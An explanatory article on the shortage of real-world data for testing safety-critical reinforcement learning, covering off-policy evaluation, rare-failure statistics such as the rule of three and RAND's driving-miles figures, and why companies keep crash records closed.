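# Scarcity of real-world datasets for testing safety-critical reinforcement learning

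## What a safety test of a reinforcement learning policy needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make a series of decisions from the results of its own actions. It has worked best where a good simulator exists, as in board games and video games, but researchers have long proposed it for work in which a mistake can injure someone or wreck a machine, such as driving, drug dosing, robotics and industrial control. Safe reinforcement learning aims to perform well while keeping harm below a stated limit. Almost all of its published tests run in simulators, because few real records contain what such a test needs.

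### Reward, safety cost and the cost limit

A program could advise a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes no insulin, on how much insulin to take. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which does damage slowly, while too much makes it low (hypoglycaemia), which is the more immediate danger. Every few minutes the program reads the state, which consists of recent glucose readings, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the last meals. It then chooses an action, either a dose or no dose, and receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer glucose stays to its target. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, often by giving each possible action a probability. A trajectory is one recorded run, from first state to last.

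The reward can account for harm. *GUIDE* (2026), a reinforcement learning system for people with type 1 diabetes, adds six terms, for glucose, meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repetition, into one hourly reward. In such a sum, enough credit on some terms can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous glucose low. Safe reinforcement learning therefore measures harm or rule-breaking at each step with a separate number, the safety cost. For insulin, the simplest safety cost is 1 for every step with glucose below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia, and 0 otherwise.

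The standard model that holds the two numbers together is the constrained Markov decision process. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the safety cost and $d$ is the cost limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to maximize expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below the limit. A safety test has to estimate the policy's expected total cost, which is the left side of the constraint.

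The limit applies to an average. For example, if the limit for 100 patients is an average of one hour of low glucose per patient per week, a policy meets it when every patient has one hour, but also when one patient has 100 hours and the other 99 have none. A test that reports only the mean gives the same result in both cases.

What the cost includes also matters. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator in which a policy recommends meals and single insulin doses while background insulin stays fixed. Their training cost includes penalties for intervening too often, so they judged the trained policies by clinical measures, chiefly the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

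For their main result, they trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each policy on a single simulated patient, and then ran them on patients absent from the training. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, below the 80% that Kwon and colleagues give as an example of the training requirement. The eighth algorithm reached only 37% on its own training patient, so its score had little room to fall. A policy can therefore satisfy its constraint on one population and break it on another, so a claim of safety means little without a named population. Testing a policy on more simulated patients takes some computer time, but testing it on more real people requires a clinical study.

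### Why a held-out test set is not enough

The usual way to test a learned system is to set aside part of the data, have the system predict the hidden answers, and count its errors. This works for an image classifier because the label is enough to mark any possible guess right or wrong. If the photograph shows a cat, "dog" and "lorry" are both wrong, whether or not anyone has ever guessed them.

A treatment record has no such label, only the dose the patient received and what followed. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) note that health care data give success rates only for the treatments patients received. To show the difference, they took public classification datasets, drew one possible answer at random for each example, and kept only the loss for that answer. One dataset has 20,000 examples in 26 classes, and about half were used for testing.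 A random draw matches a given classifier's choice one time in 26 on average, so about 385 of the roughly 10,000 test examples still show directly how that choice turned out, whereas the original data showed this for all of them.

The behaviour policy is the policy, human or machine, that produced a log. The target policy is the new policy being tested for safety, and off-policy evaluation is estimating its performance from the behaviour policy's data. A related task, offline reinforcement learning, is learning a policy from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of its difficulty to "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the logged behaviour must do something the log does not show.

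To estimate a policy's expected cost, a safety test only has to answer what-if questions, such as what a different dose would make likely for a patient in a given state. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) separates these from hindsight questions, which are the hardest kind, such as how a particular patient's night would have gone on a different dose, given how it actually went.

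Another problem is that actions change the states that come after them. A different dose at nine o'clock leads to a different glucose level at ten, possibly one that appears nowhere in the log. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a very favorable case, a policy that learns to copy an expert whose every recorded action is optimal. If the copy makes an error with probability $\epsilon$ on states from the expert's record, the bound on its expected number of errors over a run of $H$ steps grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If training could use states from the copy's own runs, the bound would grow only with $H\epsilon$.

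A policy that makes a decision every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the first formula gives about 83 errors a day and the second about 0.3. The larger figure is a worst case, and a system that recovers easily from errors may stay far below it. But 99.9% agreement with the doctors on a held-out test is compatible with either figure.

### Reweighting a log

A partial repair exists, and a good deal of the statistics in this field rests on it. Suppose the data come from a distribution $q$ while the interest is in a distribution $p$. For any quantity $f$,

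$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)]=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}f(x)\right].$$

The expectation under $p$ equals the expectation under $q$ with each outcome weighted by the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, called the importance weight. This holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every outcome that contributes to the expectation under $p$.

For a single decision, $x$ consists of a state, an action and an outcome. Both policies face the same patients with the same physiology, so the probability of the state and the probability of the outcome given the state and action cancel in the ratio. This leaves the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require a model of the patient.

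In an example with invented numbers, patients who go to bed with high glucose get either a full correcting dose of insulin or a half dose. The log covers 1,000 nights, and the cost is 1 for each night when glucose falls too low before morning.

| | Full dose | Half dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nights in the log | 100 | 900 |
| Nights with a low | 10 | 9 |
| Behaviour policy's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Target policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
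| Importance weight | 8 | 0.22 |

The raw log has 19 lows in 1,000 nights, a rate of 1.9%. The target policy gives the full dose on 80% of nights, eight times as often as in the log, so each of the 10 lows after a full dose counts eight times. It gives the half dose less often than in the log, so each of the 9 lows after a half dose counts 0.22 times. The weighted total is 80 + 2 = 82 lows, or 8.2%. Calculating the rate directly gives the same result: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. The raw rate therefore understates the target policy's risk by a factor of more than four.

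However, nearly all of that estimate comes from ten nights, each of which moves it by 0.8 percentage points. If the doctors had given the full dose on one night in 100, the log would hold about ten such nights, perhaps one of them with a low. That low would have a weight of 80 and move the estimate by eight percentage points. If they had never given the full dose, the weight would be undefined and the log would contain no information about that dose. Over a sequence of many decisions, the weights multiply and the estimate becomes even less stable.

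### The dataset a tester would want

An ideal real dataset for testing a safety-critical policy would hold the following.

- The states, complete enough to include whatever the decision-maker saw. If a nurse gave less insulin because a patient looked ill, and nobody wrote that down, the illness is a confounder: it influenced both the dose and the outcome, and it biases the estimate.
- The actions as they happened. The dose a patient took can differ from the dose on the prescription.
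- The probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. Software can store this number at the moment of choice. For human decisions an analyst has to estimate it afterwards.
- A safety cost at every step, separately for each kind of harm.
- Failures, in sufficient number to count, and near-failures too, such as a reading of 72 and falling, which show how the system gets to the edge and how it comes back.
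- Enough variety of action to give coverage, meaning that the dataset contains the situations the target policy would meet and the actions it would take there.

A policy trained on such data must be tested on data held back from training. Training selects the policy that looks best on the training data, partly because of luck that a fresh sample will not repeat. For insulin, the data should be split by patient, since two nights from the same person resemble each other. When harm is rare, splitting the data leaves few harmful events in each part. The invented log above has 19 lows, so an even split leaves nine or ten on each side.

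Fashion retail has come closer to this ideal than medicine. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) released records from a week when a Japanese clothing site assigned its recommendations at random to one of two policies. One policy picked items uniformly at random, and the other had learned from clicks. In the largest campaign, the random policy made 1.4 million recommendations with a click rate of 0.35%, and the learned policy made 12.2 million with a rate of 0.50%. The files include the probability of each choice, so a researcher can use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate, then compare the estimate with the actual rate. According to Saito and colleagues, no earlier public real-world dataset allowed that comparison.

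But those records contain no outcome worse than an unwanted shirt. The dataset has excellent coverage because its policy chose actions uniformly at random, and no hospital could choose insulin doses that way. Better record-keeping won't resolve this conflict between coverage and safety, because a log is most informative about dangerous actions when somebody has taken them fairly often.

### The 2019 list of challenges

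*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Several are engineering problems, such as sensor delays and the need to act in real time. The obstacles concerning data, safety and evaluation still apply.

The first requirement is training from the fixed logs of an existing controller. Owners usually demand a minimum performance before they let a new policy run on their system, so the proposed measure is how well the policy performs immediately after training on those logs. The second requirement is learning from few samples on the real system. According to the paper, real systems have no separate environments for training and evaluation. Exploration has to stay cautious, and the resulting logs may cover very little of the state space.

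Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expected violations of safety constraints to be "very rare in logs", and added that operators often take constraints for granted without specifying them. A dataset can therefore lack both examples of failure and a definition of it. The researchers asked evaluators to count violations of each constraint separately, run policies in deliberately altered environments, and report results for each group of users or machines as well as the average.

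The sequel, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), turned the list of challenges into software that others could run. It added the difficulties artificially to simulated tasks, which were a cart balancing a pole and several walking figures. This is a sensible way to compare learning algorithms, but it provides no evidence about any particular pump or vehicle. Insulin research has often relied on simulation too. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) reports that its method cut hypoglycaemia risk by more than 60% relative to its baselines in a simulator of type 1 diabetes.

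*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) still describes the large amounts of data that purely data-driven models may require as "costly or infeasible to collect on real systems". Its comparison of methods lists no intrinsic guarantee of stability or safety for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the system. Without such a guarantee, a claim that the policy is safe has to rest on testing.

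Researchers use substitutes when the ideal dataset is unavailable. Simulated benchmarks can produce any number of failures, but only in a programmed environment. In accelerated simulation, engineers choose a $q$ under which crashes are common, then use the reweighting identity to weight the results back to normal conditions. Paired tests run one policy both in the simulator and on the real machine to measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference in how it behaves. Logged data contain real outcomes, but under a different policy, and some methods supplement a small real sample with a large simulated one. Field trials and deployment records show the target policy itself at work, but real people are exposed to its mistakes. This last approach is the most direct, and the risk to people depends on how long the policy must run before a low failure count is meaningful evidence of safety.

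## How much real experience a safety claim requires

Simple algebra shows how many accident-free runs are needed to support a safety claim, and the number is very large for rare disasters.

### A record with no failures

Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one trial, which may be a night on insulin, a flight or a mile of road. If the trials are independent and $p$ stays constant, the probability of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

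$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.00\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 nights without a severe low, a doctor can claim a rate below about 0.3%, or one night in 333. Failures during the test raise the bound, to about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two.

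The 95% means that if a policy's failure rate were above the bound, the policy would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular policy is safe, which nobody can estimate without a prior assumption about how safe such policies tend to be.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organization. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996, the unrounded value of the 3 in the rule, by $1.09\times10^{-8}$ gives RAND's published figure of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

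The human fatality rate has risen and fallen again since then. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, also from NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or 294 million miles. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate has been higher in the second half of the year in most recent years.

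The number of miles required depends far more on location than on the year. NHTSA estimates 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts for 2025 and 1.59 in New Mexico. Showing that a system matches the local human rate would take 526 million miles without a death in Massachusetts and 188 million in New Mexico.

All these distances are minimums. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail the test 95% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time. One death would increase the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also treats each death as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so a test based on fatal crashes would require a somewhat longer distance.

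Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers. Driverless fleets have since driven much further.

### Measuring a rare rate directly

When failures do occur, a tester may want to estimate the rate itself. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by $n$. Its variance is $p(1-p)/n$, so its standard error, as a fraction of $p$, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. Setting that fraction equal to a chosen relative error $e$ and solving for $n$ gives

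$$n=\frac{1-p}{p\,e^{2}}.$$

For a failure rate $p$ of one in a million and a relative error $e$ of 10%, the number of trials $n$ is about 100 million, in which the tester would expect about 100 failures. For any small $p$, the tester needs about $1/e^2$ failures, and observing that many takes more trials when failures are rarer.

A margin of one standard error is a modest requirement, since the estimate will miss by more than that about a third of the time. For 95% confidence, $n$ has to be multiplied by $1.96^2$, or about 3.8. Kalra and Paddock, who include this factor, calculate that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected. Their fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes longer still, because the test has to detect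 a difference between two rates that may be close.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Clean miles to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

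All the distances are for 95% confidence. If a fleet really is 20% safer, a test over a distance in the last row has an 80% chance of showing it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND's model uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the 11 billion miles, since a fleet 20% safer than people would still have about 99 deaths over that distance. But the objection is right for large improvements. For a fleet 90% safer than people, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, over which the expected number of deaths is less than 0.1. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles.

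Injuries and crashes are frequent enough to test for over manageable distances, but they may not predict an automated vehicle's death rate. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for each death. An automated vehicle could have a different ratio, because it might avoid most of the low-speed collisions that people cause and still fail badly in some unusual situation at high speed.

### The curse of rarity

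Rarity also slows learning. A common training method uses each sample of experience to compute a small change to the policy that should improve the result, then averages these changes over many samples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, divide the samples into normal events, whose changes average out to zero, and critical events, which contain all the useful signal. If critical events are a fraction $\rho$ of the samples, the average over all samples has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the same average with the changes from normal events set to zero. When $\rho$ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

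This result assumes that the squared size of a sample's change doesn't depend on whether the event was critical, so an uneventful mile adds as much noise as a near-crash. Liu and Feng defend the assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's settings are random. If uneventful miles contributed nothing, the two averages would be identical and the million-fold penalty would disappear. Useful samples would still be scarce, since only one in a million would contain any signal.

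One remedy is to keep only the critical events, but someone has to identify them first. According to Liu and Feng, crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also has to learn from near-misses in which the car avoided a crash. Even a crash record may contain nothing useful in the minutes before the danger arose.

The number of possible situations makes this worse. A traffic scene varies with the weather, the light, the road layout and the behavior of everyone nearby. Ten such variables with ten values each allow ten billion combinations, so 100 recorded crashes may be 100 different kinds of crash. Liu and Feng argue that the usual tools can handle either rare events or many variables, but not both. The variance of importance sampling, the reweighting method behind accelerated simulation, can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most tests based on it cover short scenes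 with few other vehicles. Deep learning works well with many variables but needs plenty of examples. Research on unbalanced image data mostly deals with about 100 common examples for each rare one, while in driving the ratio may be a million to 1.

The claim that complex environments require more data is stronger for learning than for testing. The rule of three does not depend on the number of variables, so 275 million failure-free miles are enough on roads of any complexity if the test miles are a representative sample of future driving. Complexity becomes a problem when testers want to save miles by choosing which situations to run, as in accelerated testing, or to apply the result in another city.

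### The argument from software reliability

Aviation engineers met the same difficulty decades earlier. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

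Engineers hoped to shorten the test with the history of repairs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate, which falls as programmers remove bugs, and then extrapolates. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the rate fell from 0.98 failures per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve reaches the aviation target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs per second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

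Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million runs, independence implies that two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at the rates aviation needs, because the shared failures would be too rare to observe. It seems no safer to assume independence for several policies trained on the same data.

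Bev Littlewood, whom Butler and Finelli quote in support, made a related case with Lorenzo Strigini in the same year, using probabilities of belief. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates $\lambda$ and then sees a system run for a time $t$ without failing. The updated belief has density $te^{-\lambda t}$, so the probability of another failure-free period of the same length is

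$$\int_0^\infty te^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac12 .$$

From that starting point, a clean year justifies only an even bet on a second clean year.

These arguments apply to extremely low failure rates. If one severe low in 1,000 nights were tolerable, 3,000 nights without one would support the claim, and 100 patients could provide them in a month. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even the aviation target takes only 16 days. But the tester must also be able to tell whether each decision was right, and for a drug dose that requires a patient or a trusted simulator. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability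 in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### What prior evidence can save

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system's safety before a road test, which may include design reviews, mathematical proofs about parts of the code, simulation results and the records of similar systems. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini and other reliability researchers, lets an assessor use this evidence without specifying a full prior distribution. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $g$.

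Suppose the claim to prove is that the rate is at most $b$, which is higher than $g$. Many priors fit the assessor's statement, and the method uses the least favorable one. That prior places a probability of $\theta$ exactly at $g$ and the rest just above $b$, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(p\le b\mid\text{no failures})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta e^{-gn}}{\theta e^{-gn}+(1-\theta)e^{-bn}} .$$

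Setting the right side to 0.95 and solving gives $n=\ln\!\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)/(b-g)$. The table uses RAND's human death rate for $b$ and one tenth of that rate for $g$.

| Prior confidence that the fleet is ten times safer than people | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required distance to just over a quarter of RAND's figure, but weak prior evidence raises it above RAND's because the method assumes the worst case for anything the assessor left unstated.

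Showing a tenfold improvement with 90% confidence through failure-free driving alone would take about 2.1 billion miles, so the 90% has to come from other kinds of evidence. A regulator who doubts that the cars are even as safe as human drivers has more reason to doubt that they are ten times safer. Like the rule of three, the method also assumes that trials are independent, the failure rate is constant and test conditions match those of use. The assessor also cannot count the same miles in both $\theta$ and $n$.

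A death during the test weakens the safety claim more here than in the classical calculation. The least favorable prior can place all of the assessor's confidence that the system is safe on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To get any further, the assessor must also state the lowest failure rate the system could plausibly have.

### Software updates

Each of these calculations applies to one fixed policy. An update produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero. RAND's imagined fleet drives about 21.9 million miles a year. If its software changed every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. A policy that keeps learning while in use changes even more often.

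Developers can count miles driven before a software update if they assume that the update did no harm. This assumption is often reasonable for a small repair, and regression tests, which rerun old cases on the new software, give it some support. But a repair can introduce a fault that no old case triggers. Retraining a neural network on one kind of situation can also change its behavior in others, so it is harder to argue that a change was small.

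The same problem arises when a crash leads to a repair. The developer would like to discard the crash, since its cause is gone, but keep the crash-free miles from before it. Doing both removes the only failure from the record. Fitting a reliability growth model to the whole history is more honest, but it relies on an extrapolation that the developer hasn't tested.

### Rare catastrophes under a cost limit

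A policy that rarely causes catastrophes can still satisfy a cost limit, because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per run. One policy causes a scrape with a cost of 1 in one run out of 10. Another causes a disaster with a cost of 10,000 in one run out of 100,000 and no harm in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so both count as safe.

In a test of 1,000 runs, the clumsy policy will cause about 100 scrapes, for an average cost of about 0.1. The treacherous policy has a 99% chance of causing no failures, so its average cost will usually be zero and it will rank as the safer of the two. By the direct-sampling formula, estimating the failure rate to within 10% takes 900 runs for the clumsy policy and about 10 million for the treacherous one.

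The rule of three extends to costs. If no run can cost more than $C_{\max}$, then $n$ runs without any cost show, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost is at most about $3C_{\max}/n$. Meeting a limit $d$ therefore takes about

$$n=\frac{3\,C_{\max}}{d}$$

clean runs, or 300,000 in this example. The worst possible cost sets the length of the test, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. If the designers set the cost of every failure to 1, the number of runs falls to 30, but only because the cost no longer separates a scrape from a disaster.

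A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. The clumsy policy scores 1 on this measure and the treacherous policy scores 10, so a limit of 2 would exclude the treacherous one. This defines safety better in such cases, but checking it takes just as much experience because the disaster still occurs only once in 100,000 runs.

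## Why records of dangerous events are few and mostly closed

Companies that run automated vehicles have already driven farther than any university could afford to. Their records of crashes and near-crashes could save outside researchers a great deal of time, but the companies rarely share them.

### Inside the companies

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with these records, each from a different organization, about why the records stay private. The interviews took place by video in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. Half of the participants worked for conventional car makers or their suppliers, and half for organizations specializing in automated driving. Three had academic ties. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

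All twelve agreed that sharing data would be useful. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area keep collecting the same data on the same streets. Yet none reported using outside crash or near-crash data to design vehicles. They used public datasets mainly for purposes such as benchmarking an algorithm or publicizing their work.

Earlier researchers had blamed privacy and the volume of data. The interviewees thought both problems were manageable, since most of their companies already blur faces and they have ways to reduce the data or process it locally. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may even be an excuse for keeping data closed.

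They found a more basic barrier, which is that a dataset of dangerous events gives away how its owner works. A rival could learn several things from it:

- **How the company defines danger.** One team searches its recordings for a person lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car usually ends up there. Another company may not have thought of that.
- **How its systems are built.** File formats and labels give clues to the sensors and the machine learning models, including prototypes that the company hasn't released.
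- **Where its vehicles fail.** One engineering manager described going through every image a model had got wrong, working out why, adding similar images to the training set and testing again. The data from that process amount to a list of the vehicle's weaknesses.
- **Who might be liable.** Many rare events involve illegal behavior by drivers, such as using a phone. If companies released those recordings, drivers might stop agreeing to be recorded.

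According to the paper, this makes sharing political even within one company. The interviews it quotes are mostly about rivals, so the claim about sharing within a company has less support.

The other barrier is that the interviewees regard safety knowledge as a competitive asset. One said "the data is the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. Finding and labeling dangerous events also takes a lot of work, and one company had 600 to 700 people in the United States annotating data. Another interviewee said every company hopes to have the only dataset with the secret information in it, though participants acknowledged that no company leads in everything.

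This is a particular problem for safety testing, because companies have the most reason to hide records of a vehicle's failures, which are the most useful records for testers.

Twelve interviews are good evidence that these motives exist but weak evidence of how common they are. The researchers recruited through personal contacts because open recruitment proved difficult, so the participants may be more willing to talk than their colleagues. The views are Western, and the researchers did not observe the work directly. The participants were engineers, researchers and technical managers, not lawyers, so a company's legal department might take privacy more seriously than they did. The industry was also unsettled in 2023, when Waymo laid off staff and Cruise reduced its fleet after several incidents, and attitudes may have changed since.

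The paper proposes several remedies. Companies could publish descriptions of dangerous situations without the data that reveal how their models handle them. They could also add such situations to a shared simulator, much as developers of language models keep their data closed but compete on common benchmarks. Universities could act as intermediaries, and several participants said they would be more open to an academic partner. Governments could help pay for curation and decide which safety knowledge companies must share.

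One participant's company was also working on federated learning, in which several organizations train a common model without sharing their data. He reported gains of 30 to 40% from similar methods in healthcare, but the paper contains no independent check of that figure.

A description of a dangerous junction shows a tester where to test a policy, but the test still has to run in a simulator or on a track. Federated methods could help more, because a company could run an off-policy evaluation on its private logs and release only the estimate, though outsiders would have to trust the company's count of its own failures.

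### What regulators collect

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to disclose some crashes. The order has been in force since June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which control steering and speed together while a human driver supervises.

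Companies must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit another vehicle.

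The 2025 version reduced the reporting burden by adding the damage threshold, dropping a one-day deadline and removing some fields from the form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA keeps this version of the order after considering fourteen public comments, and requests approval to collect the reports for three more years. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for Level 2 systems.

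That is a large number of failures, and NHTSA publishes the reports every month. But a crash report describes an event in categories and free text, whereas a reinforcement learning test needs the whole trajectory. Some commenters asked for more detail, including near-misses, fleet mileage, traffic congestion and signal timing. NHTSA refused, mainly because of the extra work for companies. This is reasonable for an agency that treats the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for more information when it investigates a crash.

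For estimating risk, however, the missing mileage is a serious problem. If $a$ is some action a vehicle might take, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{crash}\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid\text{crash})\,P(\text{crash})}{P(a)} .$$

Crash reports help estimate $P(a\mid\text{crash})$, the share of crashes in which the vehicle took action $a$, but not $P(a)$, the share of all trips in which it did. Suppose 30 of 100 crashes happened on trips with hard braking. The crash reports would be the same whether vehicles brake hard on 1% of all trips or on 30%. In the first case, trips with hard braking are about 42 times as dangerous as other trips, and in the second they are equally dangerous.

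Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. All three matter to testers. Without the version, outsiders can't tell which policy was controlling the vehicle. NHTSA suggests that companies use the narrative for any relevant detail the form doesn't request. The agency can reject these requests for confidentiality, and the order doesn't allow them for other fields.

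Other plans could change what companies disclose. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary program on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation is putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an industry consortium to gather data for a national safety standard. Such a standard could specify what evidence companies must produce without making any of their logs public.

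California has its own crash form. Sandhaus and colleagues reproduce one that Cruise filed in 2021, which gives the date, time and place of the crash and the vehicles involved. According to their review, even the most comprehensive public datasets of automated-vehicle crashes lack the speed at impact, the precise location and a detailed record of how the vehicles moved.

European rules instead require event data recorders, or black boxes, in vehicles with higher levels of automation. These recorders store a few seconds of readings such as speed and braking before an impact, so their data is closer to a trajectory than any written form is. But they don't record the location, the time or the surroundings, so an analyst would know that the car braked but not what it was braking for. The data may also be hard for researchers to obtain because, according to the paper, it will probably be released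 only by court order. The European Union's Data Act creates new ways to share data that companies previously protected, but it is a general law, not a crash-reporting scheme.

### Open driving data

Some companies publish driving data, but Sandhaus and colleagues found no public dataset of real safety-critical events recorded by automated test vehicles. They cite recent reviews that found mostly everyday driving in the datasets the industry shares.

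The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds each, which record the position and speed of surrounding road users ten times a second. A researcher can estimate from a car's motion how hard it braked, but the files don't include the commands its software issued or the other actions the software evaluated.

In 2025 Waymo released its Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which has 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, along with human ratings of possible paths through them. CODA, an older collection, contains images of unusual objects on the road. Sandhaus and colleagues cite research in which the average recall of object detectors, the share of objects they find, fell to 12.8% when training data had too few such cases. Both sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but a rare scene isn't necessarily a failure. The recorded vehicle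 usually got through safely, and a still image doesn't show what any driver did next.

AD4RL, a 2024 benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, includes human driving among its 19 datasets. It converts recorded highway traffic into states, actions and rewards, so research groups don't each have to do this themselves. The actions are real human choices, but AD4RL defines the rewards. Testing a new policy still requires a simulator, because the other cars in a recording can't react to it.

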